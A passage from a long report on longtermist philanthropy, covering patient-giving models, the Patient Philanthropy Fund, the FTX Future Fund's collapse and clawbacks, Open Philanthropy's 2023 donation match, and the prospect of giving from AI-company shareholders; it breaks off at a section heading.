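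The formula is also very sensitive to η. GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59 when it values extra income for poor people, according to a discussion under *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*. With that value, the patient funder should spend 1.9% a year and the other 3.1%, so the difference between them shrinks from twentyfold to less than twofold. If η is 0.9, the patient funder's share becomes negative, which means never spending. Nobody has measured η for grants against catastrophic risk, so the formula is useful for seeing what the choice depends on, but not for setting a spending rate.

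### When the other funders are in a hurry

The calculation so far assumes a single funder. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, asks what a patient donor should do when impatient ones support the same cause. He concludes that the patient donor should often invest everything.

Suppose the two funders above care about the same cause and have $20 million between them. The patient funder wants them to spend 0.1% of that a year, or $20,000, but the impatient one already spends ten times as much, $200,000. The patient funder should therefore give nothing until the other's spending falls below 0.1% of their combined wealth. If the impatient funder keeps spending 2% of its own wealth a year, this takes about 147 years.

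An impatient funder who expects a patient one to fund later years can exploit that by spending faster. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, calls this a "first-mover advantage". It is a form of donor displacement across time, because money promised for later lets other donors spend more now.

Trammell also finds that the smaller the patient funder's share of the money, the greater its relative gain from patience. A small fund can add little while others are spending heavily, but it might eventually hold most of the money that remains. How long it must wait depends on the goal. In a reply under *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, he guessed about 50 years for a narrow cause with one other, equally rich funder. For raising human consumption overall, he guessed perhaps a thousand years, and added that such a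 fund would probably never get that far.

The argument for investing everything depends on other funders being too impatient. In 2020 Trammell estimated that donors linked to effective altruism were spending about 5% of their assets a year, which he thought a little high. But if the true yearly risk is 5% or more, they are not overspending, and the argument no longer holds. Trammell thought there was about a one-in-three chance that he would later decide he should have recommended saving less.

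### Founders Pledge's ten-year model

Instead of centuries, Founders Pledge's 2020 report looked at a single decade. Mary, an invented member, has $1 million and wants the greatest possible long-term impact. She can give it away today, or invest it in an index fund, which simply tracks the stock market, and give in ten years. The model compares the two with one multiplication:

impact in ten years = impact today × financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

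Financial returns are the growth of the money, which typically doubles in a decade before inflation. Persistence is how much of the money still reaches good projects, given the risk of theft, seizure or a change of values. The change in cost-effectiveness compares the best projects Mary could fund in ten years with the best ones today. Cost-effectiveness rises if researchers learn to find better projects, and falls if other donors fund the best ones before she does.

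Founders Pledge estimated that Mary would do nine times as much good on average by waiting. They put the chance that waiting would beat giving now at 70%, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to nearly 40 times as much good. The average is much higher than the typical result because waiting can at worst waste the whole gift but can occasionally do far more good. The figures below are invented but roughly match the published ones.

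| Result of waiting | Chance | Impact compared with giving now | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 30% | 0.5 times | 0.15 |
| Somewhat better | 45% | 3 times | 1.35 |
| Much better | 20% | 15 times | 3.00 |
| Enormously better | 5% | 90 times | 4.50 |
| Total | 100% | | 9.00 |

Half of the average here comes from a one-in-twenty chance of the best case, and the middle result is only three. If the best case were 15 times as good instead of 90, the average would fall from 9 to 5.25.

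Stock market returns cannot produce those rare results. If the money doubles and 90% of it persists, cost-effectiveness has to change by an average factor of about five for the total multiplier to reach nine. The factor of five came mostly from a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance that ten years of learning would make the best grants more than ten times as effective. Founders Pledge acknowledged that the experts disagreed, that its sample and method had important limits, and that growing competition for good projects could outweigh the learning.

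The results for other goals show how much the case for waiting depends on learning. For a donor who wants to help people alive today, the average ratio was 2.1, and waiting came out ahead only half the time. Founders Pledge attributes this to research on global poverty being older and easier to do well, which leaves less to learn. For reducing animal suffering, the average was 4.2. Waiting therefore looks best in the areas people know least about, which is reasonable, but expert guesses also deserve the least trust in those areas.

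If the donors who care most about catastrophic risk all invest their money instead of giving it, there will also be less research for them to learn from ten years later. One commenter on the report asked why donors should not pay for the insights and get them sooner.

The model also leaves out gifts meant mainly to bring in more money or people later. At the earlier estimate of 32 cents per additional dollar, a dollar spent on Longview's staff brings in about three more dollars for the field within two years, more than any index fund would earn in that time. Founders Pledge agreed that such gifts could match or beat investing, and concluded only that waiting was plausibly better and worth including in a donor's plans.

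### The fund as built

Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021 with $1 million. The donors named in Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* include Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and founders of Personio and Ginkgo Bioworks. Non-members can also contribute. Founders Pledge pays the running costs, and the money is invested in a low-cost fund that tracks global shares.

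The managers wait for what they call an extraordinary time, need or opportunity. Until then, they give away less than 1% of the fund each year, to keep in practice and build a record. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists three grants:

- $2,000 in September 2023, for knowledge about reducing existential risks
- $2,600 in August 2024, for British policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology
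- $5,393 in September 2025, to METR, for measuring how well AI systems can work on their own

The three grants total just under $10,000, so they give the committee little practice at its main job, deciding whether a moment justifies spending millions. METR was also an easy choice because Longview's public fund had given it $220,000 two years earlier. The committee would get better practice by writing down in advance which events would trigger a large grant, then publishing each year whether any had happened. Founders Pledge's description of the fund doesn't define an extraordinary time, so donors can't tell whether the managers have missed one.

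The five members of the management committee are Trammell; Sjir Hoeijmakers, who led the research behind the fund at Founders Pledge before moving to Giving What We Can; the economist Eva Vivalt; the investor Luke Ding; and Max Daniel of Coefficient Giving. They know the subject well, but Ding also sits on the boards of Founders Pledge and Longview, so the committee provides little oversight from outside a small circle.

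Under the plan, the fund can consider other investments once it reaches $10 million. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* explains that investing in private companies becomes practical at roughly that size. The fund becomes an independent charity at $100 million, when it could pay for itself and would be too large a responsibility for Founders Pledge's board, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million.

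The fund's balance was $3,249,320 in November 2026. To reach $10 million by October 2031, it must grow by about 25% a year, including gifts. It has grown from $1 million at about 26% a year so far, but keeping up that pace will require larger gifts as the fund grows. Assuming a 7% annual investment return throughout, new gifts have averaged about $310,000 a year since the launch and would now have to average about $950,000. Founders Pledge has not explained what will happen in 2031 if the fund falls short.

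### Bouchard's two arguments

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, rejects the whole idea, using global poverty as the test case. One argument concerns what recipients would prefer. A philanthropist could invest $10 billion for a century at 7% and then give poor people $8.68 trillion. But if the philanthropist gave them the $10 billion today, they could invest it themselves, end up with the same $8.68 trillion, and control the money all along. If they bought food and medicine instead, Bouchard says, that is presumably because those things would help them more.

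Trammell replied that people care too little about their own futures and their descendants, so a donor who wants what is best for all of them should be more patient than they are. Another commenter added that Bouchard's argument works only for one generation, since today's recipients may not pass the money on to the people who will need it most. Bouchard answered that the recipients' children would also rather inherit the money than see a foundation hold it for someone else.

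Bouchard's argument is persuasive for cash given to living people, because a donor needs a better reason to overrule their choices than a difference in patience. It is much weaker against the Patient Philanthropy Fund, because no one can give cash to people who will live in 2200, and giving cash to everyone alive today would be a poor way to prevent a pandemic.

The other argument is that saving a life may cost more in the future. If it costs $5,500 now, $10 billion saves about 1,818,000 lives. In a hundred years, the poorest countries may be as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life there may cost $7.5 million. The $8.68 trillion would then save only about 1,157,000 lives, or 36% fewer.

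For this to happen, the cost of saving a life has to rise by about 7.5% a year for a century, slightly faster than the investments grow. Bouchard admits that the result is highly sensitive to such assumptions. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* uses historical growth rates instead: 5.2% a year for shares over 125 years, and 2.62% a year for the income of the world's poorest tenth over 35 years. If those rates continue, cash gifts do more good the longer the donor waits. But commenters on the paper pointed out that the best health programmes may run out of room for more funding long before then.

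Trammell replied that his argument never required waiting exactly 100 years and implies only that some later date is probably better for giving than today. He is right that showing one date to be a bad choice proves little, but his claim is very hard to test because a defender can always propose another date.

Bouchard also asks why a special fund should exist when donors can invest their own money and ordinary foundations can redirect theirs in an emergency. This is a better objection to the Patient Philanthropy Fund than either of the two main arguments. Coefficient can move hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, so a $3.25 million reserve would add little in a crisis that Coefficient also recognised. The fund would matter if Coefficient's money ran out or its donors lost interest, which might take decades.

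### Whether a fund can keep its purpose

A possible answer to Bouchard is that individual donors drift from their original aims faster than institutions do. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* puts this value drift at about 10% a year for individual effective altruists and 0.5% for long-lived institutions. At those rates, 35% of individuals and 95% of institutions would keep their aims for ten years.

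The evidence for both rates is weak. The individual figure comes from surveys and one person's poll of their contacts, and it may count people as having stopped giving when they only stopped reporting it. A donor who has already paid into a donor-advised fund can't take the money back, so drift can only change which charities receive it. Trammell called his institutional figure "very tentative" and based it on a cursory look at foundations and religious orders from the past thousand years. He mentioned medieval orders that took vows of poverty but had palaces two centuries later.

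A fund with a 0.5% chance each year of abandoning its aims has a 61% chance of keeping them for a century. An institution can also fail by sticking to its aims too closely. Wiblin and colleagues discuss ScotsCare, a charity set up centuries ago for poor Scots in London, which may now have more money than it has people to help. The Patient Philanthropy Fund's broad purpose makes this problem less likely, but it also gives later trustees more room to drift from the fund's original aims.

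Founders Pledge suggested in its 2020 report that such a fund be protected by making it legally separate from Founders Pledge. The Patient Philanthropy Fund is currently a special trust inside the British arm of Founders Pledge. It will become independent only if it reaches one of the thresholds, so it lacks this important protection while it is small and may never get it.

The law is another risk. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad's view that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies, and expects even England to ban it if such foundations start to accumulate great wealth. Some governments require foundations to pay out a minimum each year, and Trammell concludes that such rules can be very harmful from a patient donor's point of view. Voters may reasonably care more about keeping private trusts from owning a growing share of the world. The legal risk isn't pressing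 for a fund with $3.25 million, but in theory patient philanthropy looks most attractive at the sizes that would provoke a ban.

### Waiting for an intelligence explosion

Short AI timelines are the most serious challenge to a fund that may wait centuries. If AI will soon settle humanity's future or make money useless, the discount rate is high. Someone who sees a 50% chance of this within ten years should use a rate of about 7% a year. If the Patient Philanthropy Fund were the only funder, that rate would imply spending about $225,000 a year, roughly 40 times its latest grant.

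Short timelines don't necessarily favour spending everything now, however. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists spend rather than save. But it is slightly more favourable to saving for people who think the critical time is near, because they may have to hold the money for only a few years.

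William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, made a bolder version of this case in 2026. They expect an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that large donors should hold most of their money until that period begins. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then because the stock market hasn't priced in the explosion. They also expect money to buy more during the explosion, because a donor could hire thousands of AI researchers to work on pandemic defences or on understanding AI systems, whereas a charity that wants to grow today has to find and train people.

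Both men described this as early research and raised objections themselves. New donors may crowd out the old ones, and donors may change their values while they wait. Both suggested that a donor could guard against a change in values by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill's main worry was that learning to give well might require real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

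Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure is 30 to 50%. For a donor with a $1 billion philanthropic budget, that would mean giving at least $300 million in about three years instead of $50 million.

Manifund's main reason for giving now is that many future donors already hold AI shares. It imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, everyone else's AI shares will have grown tenfold too. The donor's $10 billion would then be 1% of the $1 trillion the field spends each year.

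Whether that matters depends on what the money is for. If a donor wants to buy a fixed amount of AI research, $10 billion buys more than $1 billion did, however much other people spend. If other donors would have paid for the same research, or if the goal is political influence, the donor's share matters more and giving now looks better. Trammell drew the same distinction when comparing a fund's total wealth with its share of the world's wealth. For AI safety, Manifund is probably closer to the truth, since the new donors are likely to fund many of the same projects.

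It also argues that organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust, that donors need practice, and that waiting to hand hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems sounds like letting AI take over. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best gifts today are often those that would let donors give more, and more effectively, when the explosion comes. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because they build the organisations that would later need the money. Manifund has an interest in the answer, since it runs a grantmaking platform and suggests giving $100 million to its own programme, but its point about organisations doesn't depend on that.

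The expected returns are also uncertain. One commenter on Manifund's reply wrote that if outsized returns were so easy to earn, the people who could earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. A donor who bets heavily on AI shares could also lose much of the money shortly before it was needed.

Little of this supports the Patient Philanthropy Fund as it stands. Its money is in a global index, which would rise much less than a portfolio of AI companies, and the managers don't plan to change this until the balance reaches $10 million. MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

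## The loss of FTX money and the search for more donors

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Unlike the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which had started a few months earlier, it aimed to spend money as fast as it could find good projects. By June, FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, a pace of roughly $400 million a year. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn financed, gave about $18 million in all of 2022.

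### $132 million in four months

The staff used the year to test different ways to find projects. An open call gave anyone three weeks to apply, and more than 1,700 did. In a regranting programme, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them propose grants, which staff screened for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Staff also found some projects themselves.

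| Route | Grants and investments | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | $377,000 |
| Found by staff | 25 | $73M | $2.9M |
| Total (amounts rounded) | 262 | $132M | $504,000 |

Most of the money went to large grants. The 41 grants of at least $500,000 totaled $109 million, while the 119 grants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million. The fund gave more to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) than to AI ($20 million). Coefficient committed the same amount, $30 million, to biosecurity in all of 2024, so pandemic work lost an unusually large funder when FTX failed.

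Longview received one of the largest grants, $15 million, for its own grantmaking on nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research and other longtermist causes. This was more than a tenth of the total the fund had announced.

### Unpaid promises and returned gifts

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The team included Nick Beckstead, who had run the Long-Term Future Fund's first rounds, and William MacAskill. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried had tried to present himself as the world's "most generous billionaire".

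At the time it was unclear how much of the $132 million had reached grantees. Some grantees had planned around money that never came. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, dropped out when his FTX funding fell through.

Grantees who had already received their money worried that they might have to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can demand the return of gifts it made while insolvent in order to repay its creditors, which is known as a clawback. A charity could therefore be asked to return an entire grant a year after spending it on salaries.

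The best-documented repayment in this field came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The American charity received about $22.5 million from FTX in 2022 (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The British one received $4.3 million (Civil Society, 2024, *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*). They repaid all of it. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* gives the total as $26,786,503, which came from leftover FTX money and from donors who had agreed to this use.

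A full repayment is surprising, because a defendant with any arguments can usually negotiate a discount. A commenter on a post by Habryka guessed that the American charity had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts, and that it might also have wanted to avoid bad publicity from a trial. In exchange for the repayment, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, where the charity's position was stronger because most of the money had arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy.

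Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post on behalf of Open Philanthropy's legal team, relays a court-appointed examiner's findings that the FTX estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations by FTX and had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. If that total includes Effective Ventures, its share was 38%. Silicon Valley Community Foundation also settled in October 2024, apparently for about $8 million, judging from the combined figure in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024).

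The lawyers pursued the largest gifts first and decided that the smallest were not worth the expense. That makes sense for the Future Fund's own list, where recovering every grant under $50,000 would have taken 119 separate claims and brought in at most about $2 million. But the lawyers did not announce the cutoff, and Molly knew of many recipients of grants under $50,000 who had received letters.

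Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one or two years. Sharing a legal entity had made it easier to start new projects, but it also meant that a claim over one project's FTX money was a claim against the charity that held every project's money. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known of the fraud.

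### What happened to Longview's $15 million

FTX paid at least part of Longview's grant. A commenter who had read the court filing on the American settlement reported that the $22.5 million was mostly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. The Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can got about $750,000 each.

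That leaves about $18.5 million for the Centre and Longview together. Longview could have received its full $15 million by this route only if the Centre received no more than $3.5 million. The commenter did not give the split, and some of Longview's money may have come through the British charity. Either way, the full grant was returned in the settlement.

The loss of FTX money probably explains why Longview withdrew its $10 million figure for nuclear grants. In March 2022, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* had told applicants that spending could grow well beyond that amount if the first grants did well.

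Longview also came to depend more on Open Philanthropy, which gave most of its general support after FTX failed.

### One funder's share, before and after

The FTX collapse raised Open Philanthropy's share of longtermist funding even without an increase in Open Philanthropy's own spending. For example, if Open Philanthropy had been giving $200 million a year to longtermist causes, FTX $400 million and everyone else $50 million, the loss of FTX would have raised Open Philanthropy's share from 31% to 80%. The FTX figure is based on the Future Fund's early pace, while the other two are hypothetical.

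The real shares are harder to pin down, because the available estimates measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Year | Open Philanthropy's share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to the Long-Term Future Fund | 2022 | 40% | Share of $7.4M received |
| Donations to the EA Infrastructure Fund | 2022 | 84% | Share of $10M received |
| All philanthropy for AI safety | 2025 | 72% | Manifund's list of funders |
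| All philanthropy for AI safety | 2026 | 54% | The same list, using forecasts |

The 2022 figures come from Linch (2023), an appeal that Linchuan Zhang wrote with Caleb Parikh. The EA Infrastructure Fund was the Long-Term Future Fund's sister fund at EA Funds and supported effective altruism groups and projects. It depended very heavily on Open Philanthropy even before FTX failed. The rows do not form a trend, because the 2022 percentages describe two small funds and the later ones describe a whole field. No estimate here covers all longtermist giving in 2021 or 2022, when FTX would have made the most difference.

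The 40% also understates how exposed the Long-Term Future Fund was. It received $7.4 million in 2022 and gave out $10 million to $12 million, depending on the count, so it was drawing down its reserves. When FTX failed and more longtermist projects applied for money, the fund had less left to give them.

### Two dollars for every one

In the summer of 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy tried to loosen their ties. Asya Bergal and Max Daniel, who chaired the two funds, both worked at Open Philanthropy, where Claire Zabel supervised them. Zabel also sat on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds and met Parikh regularly to discuss EA Funds' strategy. In the previous year, Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000.

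EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down and that Parikh would report to a different board member. Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants to the two funds. For six months it would instead give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Ordinary fund managers could still work at Open Philanthropy, but fund chairs probably could not.

The offer required the funds to keep operating broadly as before. Open Philanthropy would not match donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such donors might leave the funds dependent on the existing major donors, which the change was meant to prevent. The match therefore rewarded the funds for finding many smaller donors.

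The table shows what the managers thought each fund could usefully spend and what they expected to receive without a special appeal.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Useful spending per month | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected donations per month | $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Same, with the match | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Monthly gap | $640,000 | $600,000 |
| Target from donors over six months | $2.7M | $1.7M |
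| Raised from donors by September 13, 2023 | $1.1M | $0.5M |
| Raised from donors by December 21, 2023 | at least $1.75M | about $0.65M |

The first announcement contained a small error. It gave $1.27 million as the additional amount needed to close the Long-Term Future Fund's gap for six months, but that sum and the expected donations would together have earned a $4 million match, $500,000 over the limit. Linch's appeal corrected this by asking the public for more, and added $200,000 for operating costs.

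By mid-September the Long-Term Future Fund had $3.3 million in new money, including the match, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Linch wrote that it was no longer very short of money, though it could still use more. By December 21, donors had used up the fund's whole match. The EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only about $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, and EA Funds didn't expect it to get the rest by the deadline at the end of January. The last row of the table is calculated backwards from those sums.

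The appeal worked well for the Long-Term Future Fund, which raised more than three times the roughly $480,000 it would have raised in four months at the old rate. But some regular donors had given earlier than usual, as Linch acknowledged, and others may have moved money from similar charities. The appeal helped the EA Infrastructure Fund much less, perhaps because it was harder to interest outsiders in building up the movement so soon after FTX.

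The match changed who could trigger Open Philanthropy's money more than where the money came from. Open Philanthropy gave two dollars for every dollar matched, so it supplied two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than the 40% it had supplied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022. But the amount the managers received no longer depended directly on pleasing Open Philanthropy's staff.

Once the match ran out, new gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund no longer brought in matching money. Open Philanthropy had promised nothing beyond the six months, though Zabel left open a later match at a lower rate. From May 2023 to March 2024 the fund spent about $500,000 a month, half of what its managers thought useful. It lasted another two and a half years without fixed support and still had money when it closed. But the new arrangement made it harder to recruit a chair. Linch had warned that few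 good candidates would leave other work to lead a fund with uncertain income, and by the end Parikh, who already ran EA Funds, was leading the fund himself.

### What a donor's dollar added

Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants. A $1,000 donation to the EA Infrastructure Fund in the autumn of 2023 therefore added $3,000 to that fund but probably took $2,000 away from those other grants.

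The table compares such a gift with one made under the earlier arrangement, when, according to Linch, an extra dollar for the funds could mean a dollar less from Open Philanthropy. This comparison assumes a full dollar-for-dollar reduction. Values are in dollars' worth of good done by the fund.

| How the donor rates Open Philanthropy's other grants | $1,000 gift with the match | $1,000 gift under the fixed grant |
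|---|---|---|
| Worthless | $3,000 | $0 |
| Half as good as the fund's | $2,000 | $500 |
| Equally good | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One and a half times as good | $0 | $1,500 |

The match offered nothing extra to a donor who trusted both funders equally, but a great deal to one who thought much less of Open Philanthropy's other choices. A donor who much preferred Open Philanthropy's judgement should have given to something else. This fits Open Philanthropy's stated aim of increasing the influence of people who had looked at the two funds for themselves and liked them.

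The calculation changes for the Long-Term Future Fund, because other donors used up its match. If they would have done so anyway, a $1,000 gift in September claimed $2,000 of matching money that a later donor would have claimed, so by January the gift had added only $1,000 to the fund. Donors could not have known in September that the match would fill, but a match that is likely to fill is worth less than it appears.

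Parikh still saw an advantage in early donations. He guessed that $100 in September was as useful as $140 three months later, because the fund had unusually good applications and little cash. Some applicants were finishing a training programme and needed an answer soon. A commenter asked why, if waiting was so harmful, the managers did not fund more researchers by paying them in instalments. Linch answered that people on three-month grants spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that paying a graduate student for part of a semester may not be possible.

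Parikh also estimated that $100 in September was worth about $350 six months later, counting the match. The match accounted for most of the difference, since it turned $100 into $300. The remaining premium for earlier money was only 17% over six months, while his other guess implied 40% over three. He said the numbers came mostly from his gut, and a donor could reasonably have accepted that earlier money was worth more while ignoring the size of the premium.

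### New payers and new judges

Open Philanthropy's match was one of several attempts to make the field less dependent on one funder. Some brought in new donors, while others gave more people a say in how money from the same sources was spent.

| Attempt | New people paying? | New people choosing? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's match, 2023 | Some, for six months | Few |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Hardly any | Yes |
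| Longview's growth since 2023 | Probably many | Some |
| Nuclear consortium, 2025 | A few | Yes, since each member decides |
| Coefficient's open funds, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Moskovitz joining the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | No | Yes |

With regranting, the money comes from the same donor but someone else chooses the grants. The Future Fund's staff liked this model best. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and suggested paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before he had to answer a law firm's offer.

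But the staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to anyone, so about $6 million of the $31 million depended on somebody else's view. More than half of the regrantors proposed nothing that the fund paid for, and 11 large grants accounted for $23 million. This suggests that regranting helps funders hear about more projects but is less useful for getting different opinions about them.

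Bankman-Fried's company was also still the only source of the money. When it failed, a hundred regrantors lost their budgets on the same day.

Several small programmes adopted this idea or a similar one in 2023. Manifund started a regranting programme of about $2 million. Lightspeed Grants offered $5 million, mostly from Tallinn, who already funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Meta Charity Funders, a donor circle open to new members, and an AI safety fund at the Foresight Institute were smaller. Together the four committed at most $9.7 million, about 7% of what the Future Fund had announced in four months, and some of that would have reached the field anyway.

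Advisers have a better claim to have found new money. Longview expected to advise on a little over $10 million in 2023, and it directed more than $75 million in 2025. Its small donors can't account for much of that growth, and neither can Tallinn or Moskovitz, who have their own organisations. Part of the growth surely comes from rising public concern about AI, which would have brought in some donors without Longview. Staff at technology and AI companies make up a growing share of Longview's donors. Its nuclear work still depends on a much smaller group.

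The nuclear consortium added a few donors, but its largest declared funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, already gave heavily to the field, so the consortium mostly improved coordination.

The largest sum from other donors, more than $200 million across all causes in 2025, came through Coefficient, the organisation the field was trying to depend on less. That money might keep some programmes running if Moskovitz lost interest, but it would not help applicants whom Coefficient's staff have turned down, because the same staff recommend the grants. Moskovitz also supplied nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, but there other people chose the projects.

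### Whether more funders make the field safer

The first argument for having more funders is resilience. Suppose five funders each supply a fifth of the money and each has an independent 2% chance of collapsing in a given year. The expected loss is still 2% of the total, the same as with one funder. But a field can survive losing a fifth of its money, and the chance of losing more than that in one year is only about 0.4%.

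Having several funders protects grantees only if the funders fail for unrelated reasons. In 2023 EA Funds attributed its own fall in donations partly to lower prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies, so its small donors had become poorer at about the same time as FTX collapsed. Fortunes from AI companies will have the same problem, because a fall in AI shares would hit most of the new donors at once. Money from people in unrelated industries, or from old endowments such as Carnegie's, would add more protection per dollar.

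A new funder can also be a risk. FTX was the field's most successful attempt at diversification. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote under Beckstead and colleagues' statement that they had considered Bankman-Fried dishonest before the collapse and had taken a Future Fund grant anyway. The commenter thought taking the grant left more of the better donors' money for other projects, and expected FTX's money to come with more freedom. Lightcone used another lender for a property loan to avoid a long entanglement. This position was careful, but it shows how wanting a second funder can weaken scrutiny of that funder.

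Independence from Open Philanthropy is harder to measure. EA Funds hoped that small projects would disagree with Open Philanthropy more openly if they had somewhere else to apply. Responding to a similar worry, another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the institute had often criticised Open Philanthropy in public and did not think this had hurt its chances of further grants. That is one grantee's impression, and an institute with a long record may feel safer than a person with a six-month stipend. Dependence also puts off donors. One longtime donor wrote that the two funds had looked like "a slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to pay their friends, but added that this might be out of date or unfair to the Long-Term Future Fund.

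Having more funders also means that more people judge each project, which can help or harm. If ten funders independently consider an unusual but excellent proposal, and each has a 20% chance of seeing its merits, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. But if they consider a harmful project, and each has only a 5% chance of missing the danger, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fund it. This second effect is known as the unilateralist's curse. Real funders read the same forums and ask the same experts, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and both effects are smaller.

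Which effect matters more depends on the work. A mediocre research paper wastes a stipend, and the field can tolerate many of those to get one good idea. Publishing a method for making a pathogen could do irreversible damage. The case for many independent funders is therefore strong for AI safety research and much weaker for biosecurity projects that handle dangerous information. If one funder refuses such a project, others should probably not fund it until they have heard why.

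Fundraising also takes staff time. EA Funds estimated that it had spent about a hundred times as long assessing grants as raising money, and concluded that it should do more fundraising. During the 2023 appeal, Linch was spending more than half of his working hours on EA Funds, mostly on communications and strategy, while applicants were already waiting too long for answers. He suggested that Long-Term Future Fund donors should cover about $400,000 a year of its costs. That is about 3% of the $12 million a year the managers wanted to spend, but nearly 7% of the $6 million a year they were spending. The actual increase in the share was smaller, because much of the cost fell when they made fewer grants. Even so, a small fund has more administration relative to its size than Open Philanthropy does, and each new fund needs its own lawyers, website and chair.

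Applying to several funders also creates extra work for applicants. A researcher who needs $60,000 and applies to four funders writes four proposals and may wait for four answers, and four sets of reviewers ask the same people for references. The nuclear consortium's shared form removes most of this duplication while each member still makes its own decision. Funders of small AI safety projects could copy it and, for risky proposals, also show every member the objections of any funder that has already said no.

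## Lightcone Commons, the Transformative AI Fund and money from AI companies

People who own shares in AI companies are the donors most likely to end the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

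Anthropic's employees are another source of money. The company matches their gifts at up to three to one, so an employee who gives $1 million could move as much as $4 million to charity (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Shareholders bear the cost of the match, which Anthropic showed to prospective investors as a non-cash expense (Weinberg, *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*). OpenAI's charitable money mostly belongs to one institution, the OpenAI Foundation, which in May 2026 held 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $220 billion (Ransohoff, *The third wave of American philanthropy*, 2026).

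The Anthropic founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to a company filing cited in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledge was worth about $79 billion in October, at the last private share price, and $33 billion more a month later. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a rush of gifts from them probably won't start before then.

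### The estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year

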